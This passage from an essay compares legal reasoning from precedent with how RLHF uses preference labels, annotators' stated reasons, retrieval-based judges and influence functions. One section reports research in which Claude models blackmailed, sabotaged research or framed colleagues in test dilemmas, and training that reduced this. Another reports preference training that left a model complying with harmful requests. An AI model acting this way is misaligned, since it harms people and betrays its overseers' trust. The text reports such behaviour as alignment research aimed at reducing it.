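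The researchers then proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or shifts the bias to another feature. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set. Tests on the responses that the model writes after training can distinguish them if they measure several features at once. The researchers reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to make this distinction.

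### How lawyers look for the ratio

Lawyers have argued for about a century over how to infer a reason from a decision. In 1928 the American legal scholar Herman Oliphant imagined a court ruling that a father did no wrong when he persuaded his daughter to break her promise to marry. Like the ginger beer case, the ruling could be read narrowly, as protecting only fathers, or broadly, as protecting anyone who persuades another person to break a promise. Oliphant nevertheless thought that scholars should study how judges respond to facts and pay less attention to what they write. Inverse Constitutional AI treats annotators in much the same way, except that annotators give no written reasons.

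In 1930 Arthur Goodhart proposed a theory of material facts, in which the opinion serves only to show which facts the judge thought important. When there was no opinion, he treated all the facts in the record as material, apart from details of person, time, place, kind and amount, so an unexplained decision sets a very narrow precedent. Tools for interpreting preference data instead identify a few features that account for as many labels as possible. This is a reasonable way to describe thousands of choices, but a feature that fits most of them may have played no part in a particular one.

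A. W. B. Simpson, a British legal historian, objected in the 1950s that a fact is material only in relation to some rule. The opaqueness of Mrs Donoghue's bottle matters if the rule concerns products that nobody can inspect before use, but not if it concerns drinks in general. So a reader needs some idea of the rule before deciding which facts are material.

Researchers face the same difficulty when they decide which features to test. Movva and colleagues hold length constant because they want to know what else matters, and they note that features resembling length otherwise turn up among the preferences. This is sensible, but it rules out length as a reason before the analysis begins. Buyl and colleagues started with 21 principles, so they also decided in advance what could count as a reason.

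Courts sometimes infer a general reason from a series of decisions. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, Lord Atkin argued that the earlier cases on particular duties of care must rest on some common principle, which he proposed was the duty to one's neighbour. He did not have to show that the earlier judges had been thinking of it. The principle gained its force because later courts accepted it as law. A developer could do something similar with Inverse Constitutional AI by reading the principles it produces, rejecting the bad ones and adopting the rest as policy. The adopted principles would then have authority whether or not they explained the original choices.

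### Using inferred reasons to check a dataset

A defender of these tools can reply that an audit does not depend on what annotators were thinking. If their choices correlate with a feature, a reward model may learn to reward that feature, whatever the reason for the correlation. Movva and colleagues make this point themselves. Predicting held-out choices is a good test for such an audit because it helps exclude explanations that merely sound plausible.

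Their work on Arena is a strong example. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When the researchers read the pairs where this feature was strongest, they found that the refusals were often correct and the winning responses unsafe. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other abilities did not suffer. To make this correction, the researchers only needed to know that training on the original votes would make a model less safe, and not why Arena's users had voted that way.

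The reason matters more when a developer wants to predict how a pattern will carry over to new prompts. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. The annotators were not obviously hostile to the subject, since 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what those users had asked. A dislike of environmentalism would produce the same choices in this dataset as a dislike of irrelevant advice, but the two would produce opposite choices when someone asks how to travel with lower emissions. A reward model that had learned to penalise environmentalism would give a lower score to the answer that person needs.

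## Recording reasons along with the choice

An annotator who rejects advice about sustainability could add the note "nobody asked about this". A developer who read it would know to train against irrelevant advice, not against environmentalism. Without the note, the developer would need thousands of choices and a statistical model to infer the reason, and might still infer the wrong one. Several research groups have therefore collected reasons along with the choices, or had a language model write them, and tested whether this improves training.

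### What annotators write

NVIDIA collected such notes for its HelpSteer2 data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result the first open general-purpose preference dataset with human-written reasons. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained the choice in free text. Three to five people judged each pair independently. NVIDIA ended up with 24,698 justifications, averaging four sentences and about 100 words.

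In one example from the annotators' guidelines, a user asks for four ways to increase the emission of oxygen, listed under lower-case letters starting from D. One response follows the instruction. The other uses capitals and recommends exercise, which consumes oxygen. The sample justification for preferring the first response is that the user specified lower-case letters and the second response gets the facts about respiration wrong. With only a preference label, readers would have to guess both reasons. But the justification leaves open whether either fault alone would have decided the choice, which a lawyer would want to know.

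Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify one justification for each of 6,618 pairs. Of these justifications, 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence and 23.6% length. Only 5.9% mentioned friendliness, humour or other matters of style, and 1.4% mentioned whether a response agreed with the user or matched the user's way of writing. Earlier research had found that such factors substantially influence people's choices, so Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. They may be right, but the annotators had just rated every response for helpfulness and correctness, so those words were fresh in their minds, and an annotator swayed by a friendly tone might not know it or want to admit it. The reason "more helpful" also does little more than repeat the choice.

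To find out whether the justifications improve a reward model, the researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 to write a justification and then name the winner. Another version learned only to name the winner. They tested both on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two responses:

| RewardBench category | Training on the choice alone | Training on full justifications |
|---|---|---|
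| Chat | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Chat-Hard | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Overall | 90.0 | 88.1 |

The human reasons lowered the overall score by about two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model works out why a response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating human explanations. But the reasons helped in Chat-Hard, where models must separate great general answers from merely good ones, as these annotators did. Most of the loss came in Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks, with justifications in no fixed form, and that more structured reasons might give another result. Still, their best reward model, which scored 94.1, used ratings and the strength of each preference but none of the written reasons.

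When the researchers needed one justification per pair, they drew it at random from the annotators whose choice matched the overall result. A court could not choose among its judges' reasons this way. Judges who agree on the outcome for different reasons write separate opinions, and later courts have to work out which, if any, is binding. The variety was useful for training, since models that learned from up to three justifications per pair scored 88.1, compared with 86.1 for models that learned from one.

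### Adding reasons to preference training

A language model can also supply the reasons. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, showed a model each prompt, the two responses and the recorded choice, and asked it to explain the choice. They then trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, with DPO, the method that learns directly from labels, and gave it the extra task of producing the explanation. In simplified form, the penalty for each pair is:

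loss = −log sigmoid(score gap) − γ × log P(explanation | prompt, choice)

The first term is the usual loss on the preference label. The second term gets smaller as the model assigns the explanation a higher probability, and γ sets that term's weight.

On one dataset, Orca, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs before the model beat its starting version in 60% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. With explanations, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate later passed 66%. In direct comparisons, the model trained with explanations beat the ordinary DPO model more than 60% of the time on both datasets tested. Its answers were also much shorter, less than a fifth as long on Orca. Ordinary DPO produced a long-winded model even though the chosen responses in Orca are shorter on average than the rejected ones. Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the explanations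 mention conciseness.

The content of the explanations mattered. When the researchers shuffled them so that each pair had another pair's explanation, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the original explanations. When they reversed the meaning of each explanation, the model won 10%. They did not compare these two models with ordinary DPO, so they did not directly test whether a bad reason is worse than none, though it probably is, given how rarely these models won.

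Broad explanations also worked faster than detailed ones, apparently because terms such as "clear" and "concise" recur from pair to pair. Just and colleagues offer a theoretical account of why explanations help. A model that learns from choices alone can absorb accidental details of the prompts and responses, and the more it absorbs, the worse it may do on new pairs. An explanation reduces this risk if it predicts the choice and contains little else.

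But the model wrote these explanations after learning which response had won, so they don't record the reasons for the choice. In the second dataset, UltraFeedback, the judgments also came from a model, GPT-4. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible explanation makes a label easier to learn from, but the method didn't depend on whether the explanation was the annotator's own.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to explain their choices. In their main example, a person chooses between two mushrooms that differ in colour, shape and weight, then describes which features mattered. If she mentions only colour and shape, the researchers infer that weight made no difference to her. They copy the pair, swap the two weights, keep her choice as the label and add the copy to the training data. A choice with k unmentioned features yields 2^k − 1 extra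 pairs this way, or 15 if she leaves out four.

Recording reasons could help where length and accuracy always go together in the preference data. If an annotator names only accuracy as the reason for a choice, the developer has grounds to add a pair in which a short, accurate answer beats a long, inaccurate one. Training on that pair would correct a reward model that had learned to score length alone.

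A lawyer would not infer from the annotator's silence about length that length did not matter to her. On the reason model, a decision for the accurate answer ranks accuracy only above whatever favoured the other answer at the time. In the swapped pair, length now favours the inaccurate answer, so the earlier decision would leave the case open. The annotator may not have mentioned length because it and accuracy favoured the same answer, and she might hesitate when they conflict.

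In simulated tasks about picking mushrooms and booking flights, Peng and colleagues' method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than a method that used only choices. In a study with people, the extra questions did not significantly increase participants' effort. The method assumes that an option's value is the sum of the values of its features, which is more plausible for mushrooms than for medical advice. It is also easier to swap the weights of two mushrooms in a table than to swap the accuracy of two essays, which someone would have to rewrite.

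### Reward models that write before they score

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained conventional reward models and generative ones, which write a critique before they score, on a newer NVIDIA dataset. It has 40,476 pairs, each with human choices and justifications of one or two sentences. The best critique-writing models beat the best conventional ones by 84.2 to 82.4 on a test called RM-Bench and by 75.1 to 73.7 on another, JudgeBench. The two leaders on RM-Bench had both learned from the multilingual part of the data, and their results differ a great deal by category:

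| RM-Bench category | Score only | Critique, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| Code | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Safety | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| Overall | 82.4 | 84.2 |

All of the gain came from mathematics and code, where writing things out helps a model check an answer. On chat, the critique-writing model scored nine points lower. Even the chat questions test correctness more than taste, because RM-Bench's wrong answers are good ones with errors inserted. NVIDIA could not get the critique method to work with the Llama model behind its conventional reward models, so it switched to a smaller model built for reasoning, and some of the gain in mathematics may come from that change. A critique also takes more than 100 times as much computation as a plain score.

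These critiques are the model's reasons, and a model can match the annotators' choices on grounds that the annotators would reject.

With a rubric, a person or a model writes the criteria before anyone judges a response. Legally trained annotators wrote the rubrics for LegalRewardBench, for example. A rubric is closer to a statute than to a judicial opinion, because it sets general standards in advance and has to be applied to cases its author did not foresee.

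A rubric's most important decision, how to weigh the criteria, also tends to be hidden in the scoring formula. Suppose a rubric for the ibuprofen question gives two points for accuracy, one for brevity and one for a calm tone. An accurate answer that is neither brief nor calm would then tie with one that is brief, calm and wrong. Anyone can see which qualities count, but the rubric need not explain why accuracy is worth as much as the other two together. An annotator who wrote "I chose this one because it was accurate, although the other was shorter and calmer" would have explained how they weighed these qualities.

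### Explained advice at Anthropic

The largest reported benefit from explanations comes from Anthropic work that does not use preference labels. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests.

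The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant facing similar temptations and resisting them. The rate fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their scores from the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers then produced new transcripts by instructing the assistant to think about honesty, openness and the rules it worked under, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but was more likely to discuss its values as it did. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data cut it to about 1%.

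A dataset of ethical advice did equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, the user faces a dilemma and Claude explains what to do and why. They are very different from the test, where Claude itself has to act. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Anthropic's experience with released models fits this result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like the test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that was not trained on such cases.

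The quality of the explanations made a large difference. As a last step in preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the response to fit it. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

The drop from 15% to 3% is the most relevant result here, because the assistant behaves well in both sets of transcripts and mainly the explanations differ. But the added instructions may also have changed the responses in other ways. Claude wrote the explanations following Anthropic's principles, so they are not annotators' reasons. The model also learned by imitating whole responses, and nobody has shown that adding a sentence of justification to each preference label would have a comparable effect.

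In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. The examples were consistent with more than one set of reasons, so two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

Anthropic has since sounded less confident. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who saw the same problem with their most direct method and warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations. But Anthropic would probably not describe the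 problem this way seven months later if explained training had solved it.

### Reasons invented after the choice

The main objection to recording reasons is that people may not know why they made a choice, and may make up a reason when asked. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they talked instead about differences between the stockings that didn't exist.

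Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a more dramatic version in 2005. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes how participants picked the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but three times used a card trick to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed at once only 13% of the time. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared the wording of these explanations with that of genuine ones, including how certain, specific and emotional they were, and found no significant difference. Johansson and Hall called the effect choice blindness.

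Wu tried the same trick on preference annotation. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's early dataset. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants raised no objection to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

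The experiment made swaps easy to miss. The justification page showed only one response, whereas almost all of the HelpSteer2 justifications discuss both. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that they had not chosen the displayed response, so criticising it was not enough. Some participants justified the swapped response with points that came from the one they had picked. Most importantly, the experiment shows that people can invent a convincing reason, but not that they always do. They may still correctly describe their reasons for choices they did make.

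There is also evidence that many participants in such experiments notice more swaps than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, while showing them photographs they had or had not chosen. In the first of two experiments, 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, they correctly identified most of the swaps they had not objected to, and their pupils had widened at those as well. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten who never objected, nine said they had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment.

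This is reassuring about people's self-knowledge, but much less so about their written reasons. Eight of those ten said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They apparently knew they had chosen the other one, and justified this one anyway because the task called for a reason. An annotator who must fill in a text box for every pair in a queue has the same incentive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often have no genuine preference to report. If so, they will write reasons for those choices too.

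Judges have faced this complaint for a century. The American legal realists, a loose movement of the 1920s and 1930s, held that written opinions explain little about why judges decide as they do. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in 1929 that he waited for a hunch about the right result and then looked for the legal reasoning. Jerome Frank, a lawyer and later a judge, argued in 1930 that judges mostly work backwards from their conclusions. Oliphant's advice to watch what judges do with the facts came from the same suspicion. If the realists were right, asking annotators for reasons would add the same kind of after-the-fact justification to preference data.

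### Holding someone to a reason

Defenders of written opinions can accept nearly all of this. They reply that an opinion is meant to justify a decision, which it can do without describing what went on in the judge's head. *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper on made-up explanations, draws a similar line with three imaginary people who have chosen among the identical stockings. Sylvia chose her pair because she thinks it is the brightest, and she reports this reason correctly, although the pair is no brighter than the others. Roberto does not know what moved him and gives a false account. Swati takes the question as a request to justify her choice and never tries to work out what caused it. The paper faults Swati too, because she ends up believing something false about the stockings. But courts ask judges for the same kind of justification, and so does a form that asks annotators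 to "justify" a preference.

Giving a reason creates the commitment that Schauer describes even if the reason is insincere. Suppose that Lord Atkin felt sorry for Mrs Donoghue and thought of the neighbour principle afterwards. The man with dermatitis could still have relied on the principle, even if the makers of his underwear had proved that it began as an excuse. A published reason also restricts the judge who gave it. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court wrote in a 1989 essay that once he had announced a general rule in one case, he could not drop it in the next merely because he disliked the result. A judge who expects this has some cause to avoid reasons that she would not want to apply again, even if she begins with a hunch.

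Giving reasons is supposed to keep judges honest because they can be held to those reasons in a later case, but annotators seldom have a later case. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Each of its 40,476 pairs received three to five judgements, so annotators averaged about 19 to 32 judgements each, not counting pairs that NVIDIA later discarded. The pairs covered general questions, science, 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. An annotator who wrote that accuracy mattered most was therefore unlikely to meet another pair that tested her on it, and nobody would have held her to that reason if she had.

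NVIDIA could take over the commitment to the good justifications by adopting them as policy. It published the justifications with the dataset, which lets outsiders read them but does not commit the company to any of them.

A model might also be easier to hold to its reasons than a crowd of annotators. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between two responses, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. With their written reasoning still in the conversation, nine of the fifteen almost always objected. When Wu had them give a choice without reasons, four became much more likely to accept the false account. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting it 1.5% of the time to 51.7%. For those four, the written reasons worked as a record they could check later claims against. The record did not make them stand by their choice, though. When Wu correctly stated what they had chosen but pressed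 them to reconsider, the typical model gave way in 91% of cases.

Wu recommends, among other remedies, that annotators deliberate and state their criteria before they choose. That would at least stop them from inventing criteria to fit a choice they had already made, and it would give a reviewer a standard to apply. Even an invented reason can provide such a standard. The participant who praised the answer about Lucifer gave accuracy as the reason, and a reviewer who checked for accuracy would have rejected the answer, because Lucifer is not a planet. But according to Wu, standard RLHF pipelines have no step for correcting a label after the annotator has submitted it.

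## Citing the past judgements behind a new one

People can check a later result against an annotator's reason only if they know that the result depended on her label. Courts show this kind of dependence by citing the decisions they rely on. When the Privy Council found for the man with dermatitis, it cited *Donoghue v Stevenson*, so anyone who doubted the ruling could read *Donoghue* and decide whether it covered underwear. Chen and Zhang call this "trust but verify", because readers can follow the citations back and inspect each decision.

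A reward model outputs a single number. If it scores a long answer about the capital of Italy at 2.4, the Paris label may have contributed to that score along with thousands of others, but the output doesn't identify any of them. A generative reward model also writes a critique. Its usual instructions, as in an example Lambert reproduces, are to be impartial, weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, and ignore length and the order of the responses. The prompt contains these general standards and the two responses, but no past choices for the critique to cite.

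### Methods that keep their cases

The simplest way to decide from past cases is the nearest-neighbour method. A program stores every case with its outcome, finds the few stored cases most similar to the new one and adopts their most common outcome. If the program removed a forum comment, a moderator could ask why and get a list of, say, five similar comments, four of which people had removed.

Case-based reasoning is more elaborate. The computer scientists Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it in 1994 as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Given the ibuprofen question, a program might retrieve an earlier question about a different painkiller, adapt its answer, revise that answer after a pharmacist objects, and retain the corrected version for next time. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, count research on AI and law among the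 main streams of work that gave rise to case-based reasoning.

RLHF compresses its cases into weights. The developers could delete the whole dataset after training without changing any score. To withdraw one bad label, they would normally have to retrain the model, whereas removing a case from a nearest-neighbour collection takes effect at the next decision.

Compressing preference pairs into weights has advantages. A reward model doesn't have to search 100,000 pairs each time it scores a response, and it can combine what it learned from pairs that look nothing alike. Methods that keep their cases usually rely on weights too, because a trained network measures how similar two texts are. A reader can see which cases were used, but not necessarily why they counted as similar.

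### How case law grounding works

Chen and Zhang's system, case law grounding, keeps its cases and decides in three steps:

1. An embedding model turns the new case into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the 15 past cases with the most similar lists.
2. A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applying.
3. The system adopts the most common outcome among the precedents. The most similar case breaks a tie, and it also settles the matter if the decision-maker accepts no precedents at all.

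Chen and Zhang compared this with decisions based on written rules, in two tasks. The first was to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities: r/Coronavirus, r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts. The correct answer was what the community's moderators had done. The second was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was the average rating, rounded to a whole number, from either people who had seen toxic posts but never been the target of one or people who had both seen them and been a target.

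The 95 participants, 60 from the research platform Prolific and 35 from Reddit, resembled the groups whose decisions they had to match. Each judged ten cases, using either rules or precedents. The researchers ran the same comparison with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy case law grounding gained over written rules:

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
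|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity: seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These gains are large, but some of the human results rest on few cases: the r/Coronavirus figure comes from a single batch of ten comments. On another set of cases, which only the language model judged, precedents beat rules in all six groups tested, including r/AmItheAsshole and a group of raters who had never seen toxic posts. However, the gain in r/Coronavirus fell to 9.2 points.

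The design also favoured precedents because they came from the same community or group whose decisions counted as correct. Chen and Zhang used the same general toxicity rules for every group, so the rules could not have reflected how people who had been targets rate posts differently. The experiment is good evidence that a group's past decisions predict its next one better than its written rules do, but it doesn't show that the decisions were better.

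Participants saw only the outcomes of past decisions, such as that moderators had removed a comment, and not the reasons. They also did not have to explain why they marked a decision as a precedent. Chen and Zhang left out written arguments because these take too much work at the speed moderation requires. Their precedents therefore contained no more reasoning than preference labels do. This is encouraging for using existing preference data as case law, because it suggests that people can make good use of bare outcomes if they see the old cases and judge which ones apply. A label would still be harder to reuse than a moderator's decision, because it only ranks two responses.

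The look-up adds work because somebody has to read up to 15 old cases to decide a new one, and in moderation this means reading more abuse. The number of cases needed also varied, with accuracy levelling off after three to five retrieved cases in r/Coronavirus and one of the toxicity groups but still improving at ten in r/Games.

### Binding precedents compared with examples

Lawyers distinguish binding precedents from persuasive ones, which courts may consider but need not follow. A lawyer who relies on a persuasive precedent has to argue that the court should adopt its reasoning, as CEB, a Californian legal publisher, explains. Chen and Zhang's participants used past cases in both ways. After marking the precedents, they also gave their own decision, which did not have to match the precedents' most common outcome.

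In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules. The participants had just read and sorted the relevant cases, and a simple vote among the cases they accepted did beat the rules. They seem to have known which past decisions mattered but given their own opinions too much weight. Both comparisons are with the rules, so they are only indirect evidence that binding decisions are better than free ones.

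The result was the reverse in r/AmItheAsshole, where free decisions beat the rules by 20.0 points and binding precedents brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang point out that some comments there describe complicated situations, so a relevant case can still have the wrong outcome for the new one because of some other detail. Retrieval also works less well on long texts, which are more likely to resemble each other by chance.

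A nearest-neighbour method would accept all 15 retrieved cases as precedents, so comparing it with case law grounding isolates the effect of judging relevance. If moderators removed nine of the 15 retrieved comments and kept six, the nearest-neighbour method removes the new comment. But if a participant accepts only two of the removed comments and four of the kept ones as precedents, case law grounding keeps it. Chen and Zhang plot the nearest-neighbour results next to their own but give no numbers or significance test for the gap. Their findings therefore support using past cases more firmly than they support having someone judge which cases apply.

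A vote among precedents is also a crude substitute for how courts resolve conflicting decisions. In law, one ruling from the highest court outweighs any number from lower courts. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds a court hierarchy and a chronological order to a formal model of precedent, because without them the model cannot represent an overruled decision. Case law grounding gives last week's decision the same vote as an old one that the community may since have abandoned.

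The legal realists would also object that the language model sees the outcome of each past case when it decides whether that case is relevant, so it could accept the cases that support a decision it is already biased toward. People could do the same. But case law grounding has an advantage over an ordinary judicial opinion, because the system calculates the decision from the cases it cites. Even a biased selection therefore accurately records what produced the outcome, and another person can review the same 15 cases and challenge the selection.

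### Model judges that look up past judgements

Several recent systems show a model past human judgements when it evaluates something new. *Relic* (2025) does this for reward models in Indian languages with little training data, by retrieving relevant examples and placing them in the prompt before the response to be scored. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives its model a set of comparisons labelled with the preferences of one type of person, and the model predicts which of two new responses that type of person would prefer. A developer can change the prediction by swapping in someone else's choices, without retraining the model.

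The most widely available system may be MemAlign, which is part of MLflow, an open-source toolkit for machine learning. It adapts a model judge to experts' feedback without changing the model's weights. When an expert explains a correction, MemAlign extracts a general guideline, such as judging safety by intent and not only by language. It also stores specific examples, particularly ones the judge got wrong. For each new evaluation, the judge receives all the guidelines and the most relevant examples. MLflow compares this to human judges consulting "both a rulebook and case history". MLflow's *Judge Alignment* lists MemAlign as the default method for aligning a judge with human feedback.

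Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, at the software company Databricks, tried it on nine judges that assess machine-learning notebooks written by the company's AI assistant. Before alignment, the judges' scores differed from those of human experts by as much as 0.68 points on average, on a three-point scale. About 50 labelled examples reduced the error by 74 to 89% on the three worst dimensions, and a follow-up study found that both the guidelines and the examples were essential. The company was testing its own product, and the three dimensions were likely to improve somewhat anyway because they were picked for being the worst, though hardly by this much.

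A judge built to check whether models comply with Chinese content regulations comes closer to a law report. According to *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), when an expert corrects one of its judgements, DeepSeek's model turns the correction into a general rule and an example. The system adds the rule only after checking it for conflicts with existing rules. The example contains a summary of the question, the correct judgement and the basis for it. The stored case therefore has facts, an outcome and a reason, and the reason comes from the expert, although a model words it.

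All of these systems can list the past judgements they retrieved. The list shows which judgements the judge had available, but not which ones it relied on, because the model reads the examples and then generates the most probable verdict. Chen and Zhang considered the way models use examples in a prompt opaque and unreliable, so they let the language model select precedents but not decide the case. Most retrieval systems for model judges use past judgements as examples, an arrangement that mostly failed to beat written rules when people tried it. But models may well handle examples better than people do, as the Databricks results suggest.

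Stored judgements can also spread mistakes. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that work in several steps, describes systems that turn past evaluations into critique templates or collections of known failures. It reports that in one early system, memory appeared to help little and may have carried errors from one judgement into later ones.

### Estimating which labels moved a score

A defender of reward models can reply that the link between labels and scores still exists after training, and that researchers can recover it. The obvious method is to remove a label, retrain the model and see how the score changes. Doing this for each of 100,000 labels would take 100,000 training runs. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They ask how a score would change if one label counted slightly more:

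influence on the score = −(gradient of the score) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's penalty)

A gradient lists how much a quantity changes when each weight changes a little. The last term therefore describes how the label pulls on the weights, and the first describes how the score responds when the weights change. H, the Hessian, measures how strongly the whole dataset constrains the weights.

The 73 to 27 split over the two Paris answers illustrates this, with the score gap as the only adjustable number. One more label for the shorter answer has a loss gradient of 0.73 with respect to the gap, and H is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197. Dividing 0.73 by 0.197, and then by 100 because the new label is added to a hundred others, gives an estimated drop in the gap of 0.037, compared with an actual drop of 0.036.

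The estimate is less reliable for groups of labels. Adding up the effects of removing each of the 27 labels for the shorter answer predicts that the gap would rise by about 1, but with no opposing labels left, the gap would grow without limit.

Real reward models are much harder to analyse. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model that was built on Llama 3 and had 42 million adjustable weights. H would have nearly two quadrillion entries for this model, so they approximated it. They also compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Preparing 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours.

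To find bad labels, the researchers collected 2,629 pairs in which annotators had chosen a helpful, short response, then looked for training labels that made the reward model worse at predicting those choices. When they reversed some labels to favour long responses, the method separated the altered labels from the others with an AUC of 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5. They then applied the method to Anthropic's original helpfulness data and asked people to review the 100 labels it rated most harmful. The reviewers considered 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels picked at random.

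So influence functions can find something real in preference data with a practical amount of computation. But Min and colleagues could not measure how accurate the individual estimates were, because calculating exact influence is infeasible for a model of that size. Their results also depended on suitable comparison pairs, and the AUC fell to 0.62 when they took those pairs from a different dataset. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), an even smaller project, had to discard the original posts to fit its budget, so its reward model scored summaries without access to the posts they summarised.

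Tests of influence functions on other kinds of training data give more reason for caution. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, report that with existing methods the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Their proposed method allows for this randomness and reliably found examples planted to change a model's opinions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked its influence scores by training 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed, but cautions that the scores may not predict the size of a removal's effect. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small models and found that the examples with the most influence on an output are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question.

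*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces behaviour to preference labels with a method that needs less computation. After preference training with DPO, the open model OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before, when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The researchers fed the chosen and rejected responses of each training pair to the model from before DPO and recorded the difference in its internal activity. They did the same with harmful and harmless replies to requests of this kind, then ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely each pair's difference matched the one between those replies.

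Most of the top pairs were harmful requests where the response that complied was labelled as better. Xiao and Aranguri checked the ranking by retraining. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful replies from 7.6% to 2.9%, and reversing their labels cut it to 1.7%. Removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.7%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients. The gradient method did better when removing 3,000 pairs, but worse when removing 30,000.

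This is probably the best evidence so far that researchers can trace a model's behaviour to its preference data. But 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the dataset, far too many for anyone to read as a citation, and the evidence applies to the group rather than to any single pair. The labels came from GPT-4o's grades, not from human annotators. Xiao and Aranguri have not tested the method on RLHF, where tracing an answer to a label takes two steps, from the language model back to the reward model and from there to the label. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes attribution in the reinforcement-learning stage as a critical gap.

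### A label that causes a score may not justify it

Even with better attribution, influential labels would not be precedents. Suppose a developer could list, without error, the 50 labels that did most to raise a response's score. The list would be equally correct whether the annotators had chosen carefully, clicked at random or been swayed by a confident tone. A judge who cites a case, by contrast, claims that it supports her ruling, and an opponent can dispute that claim.

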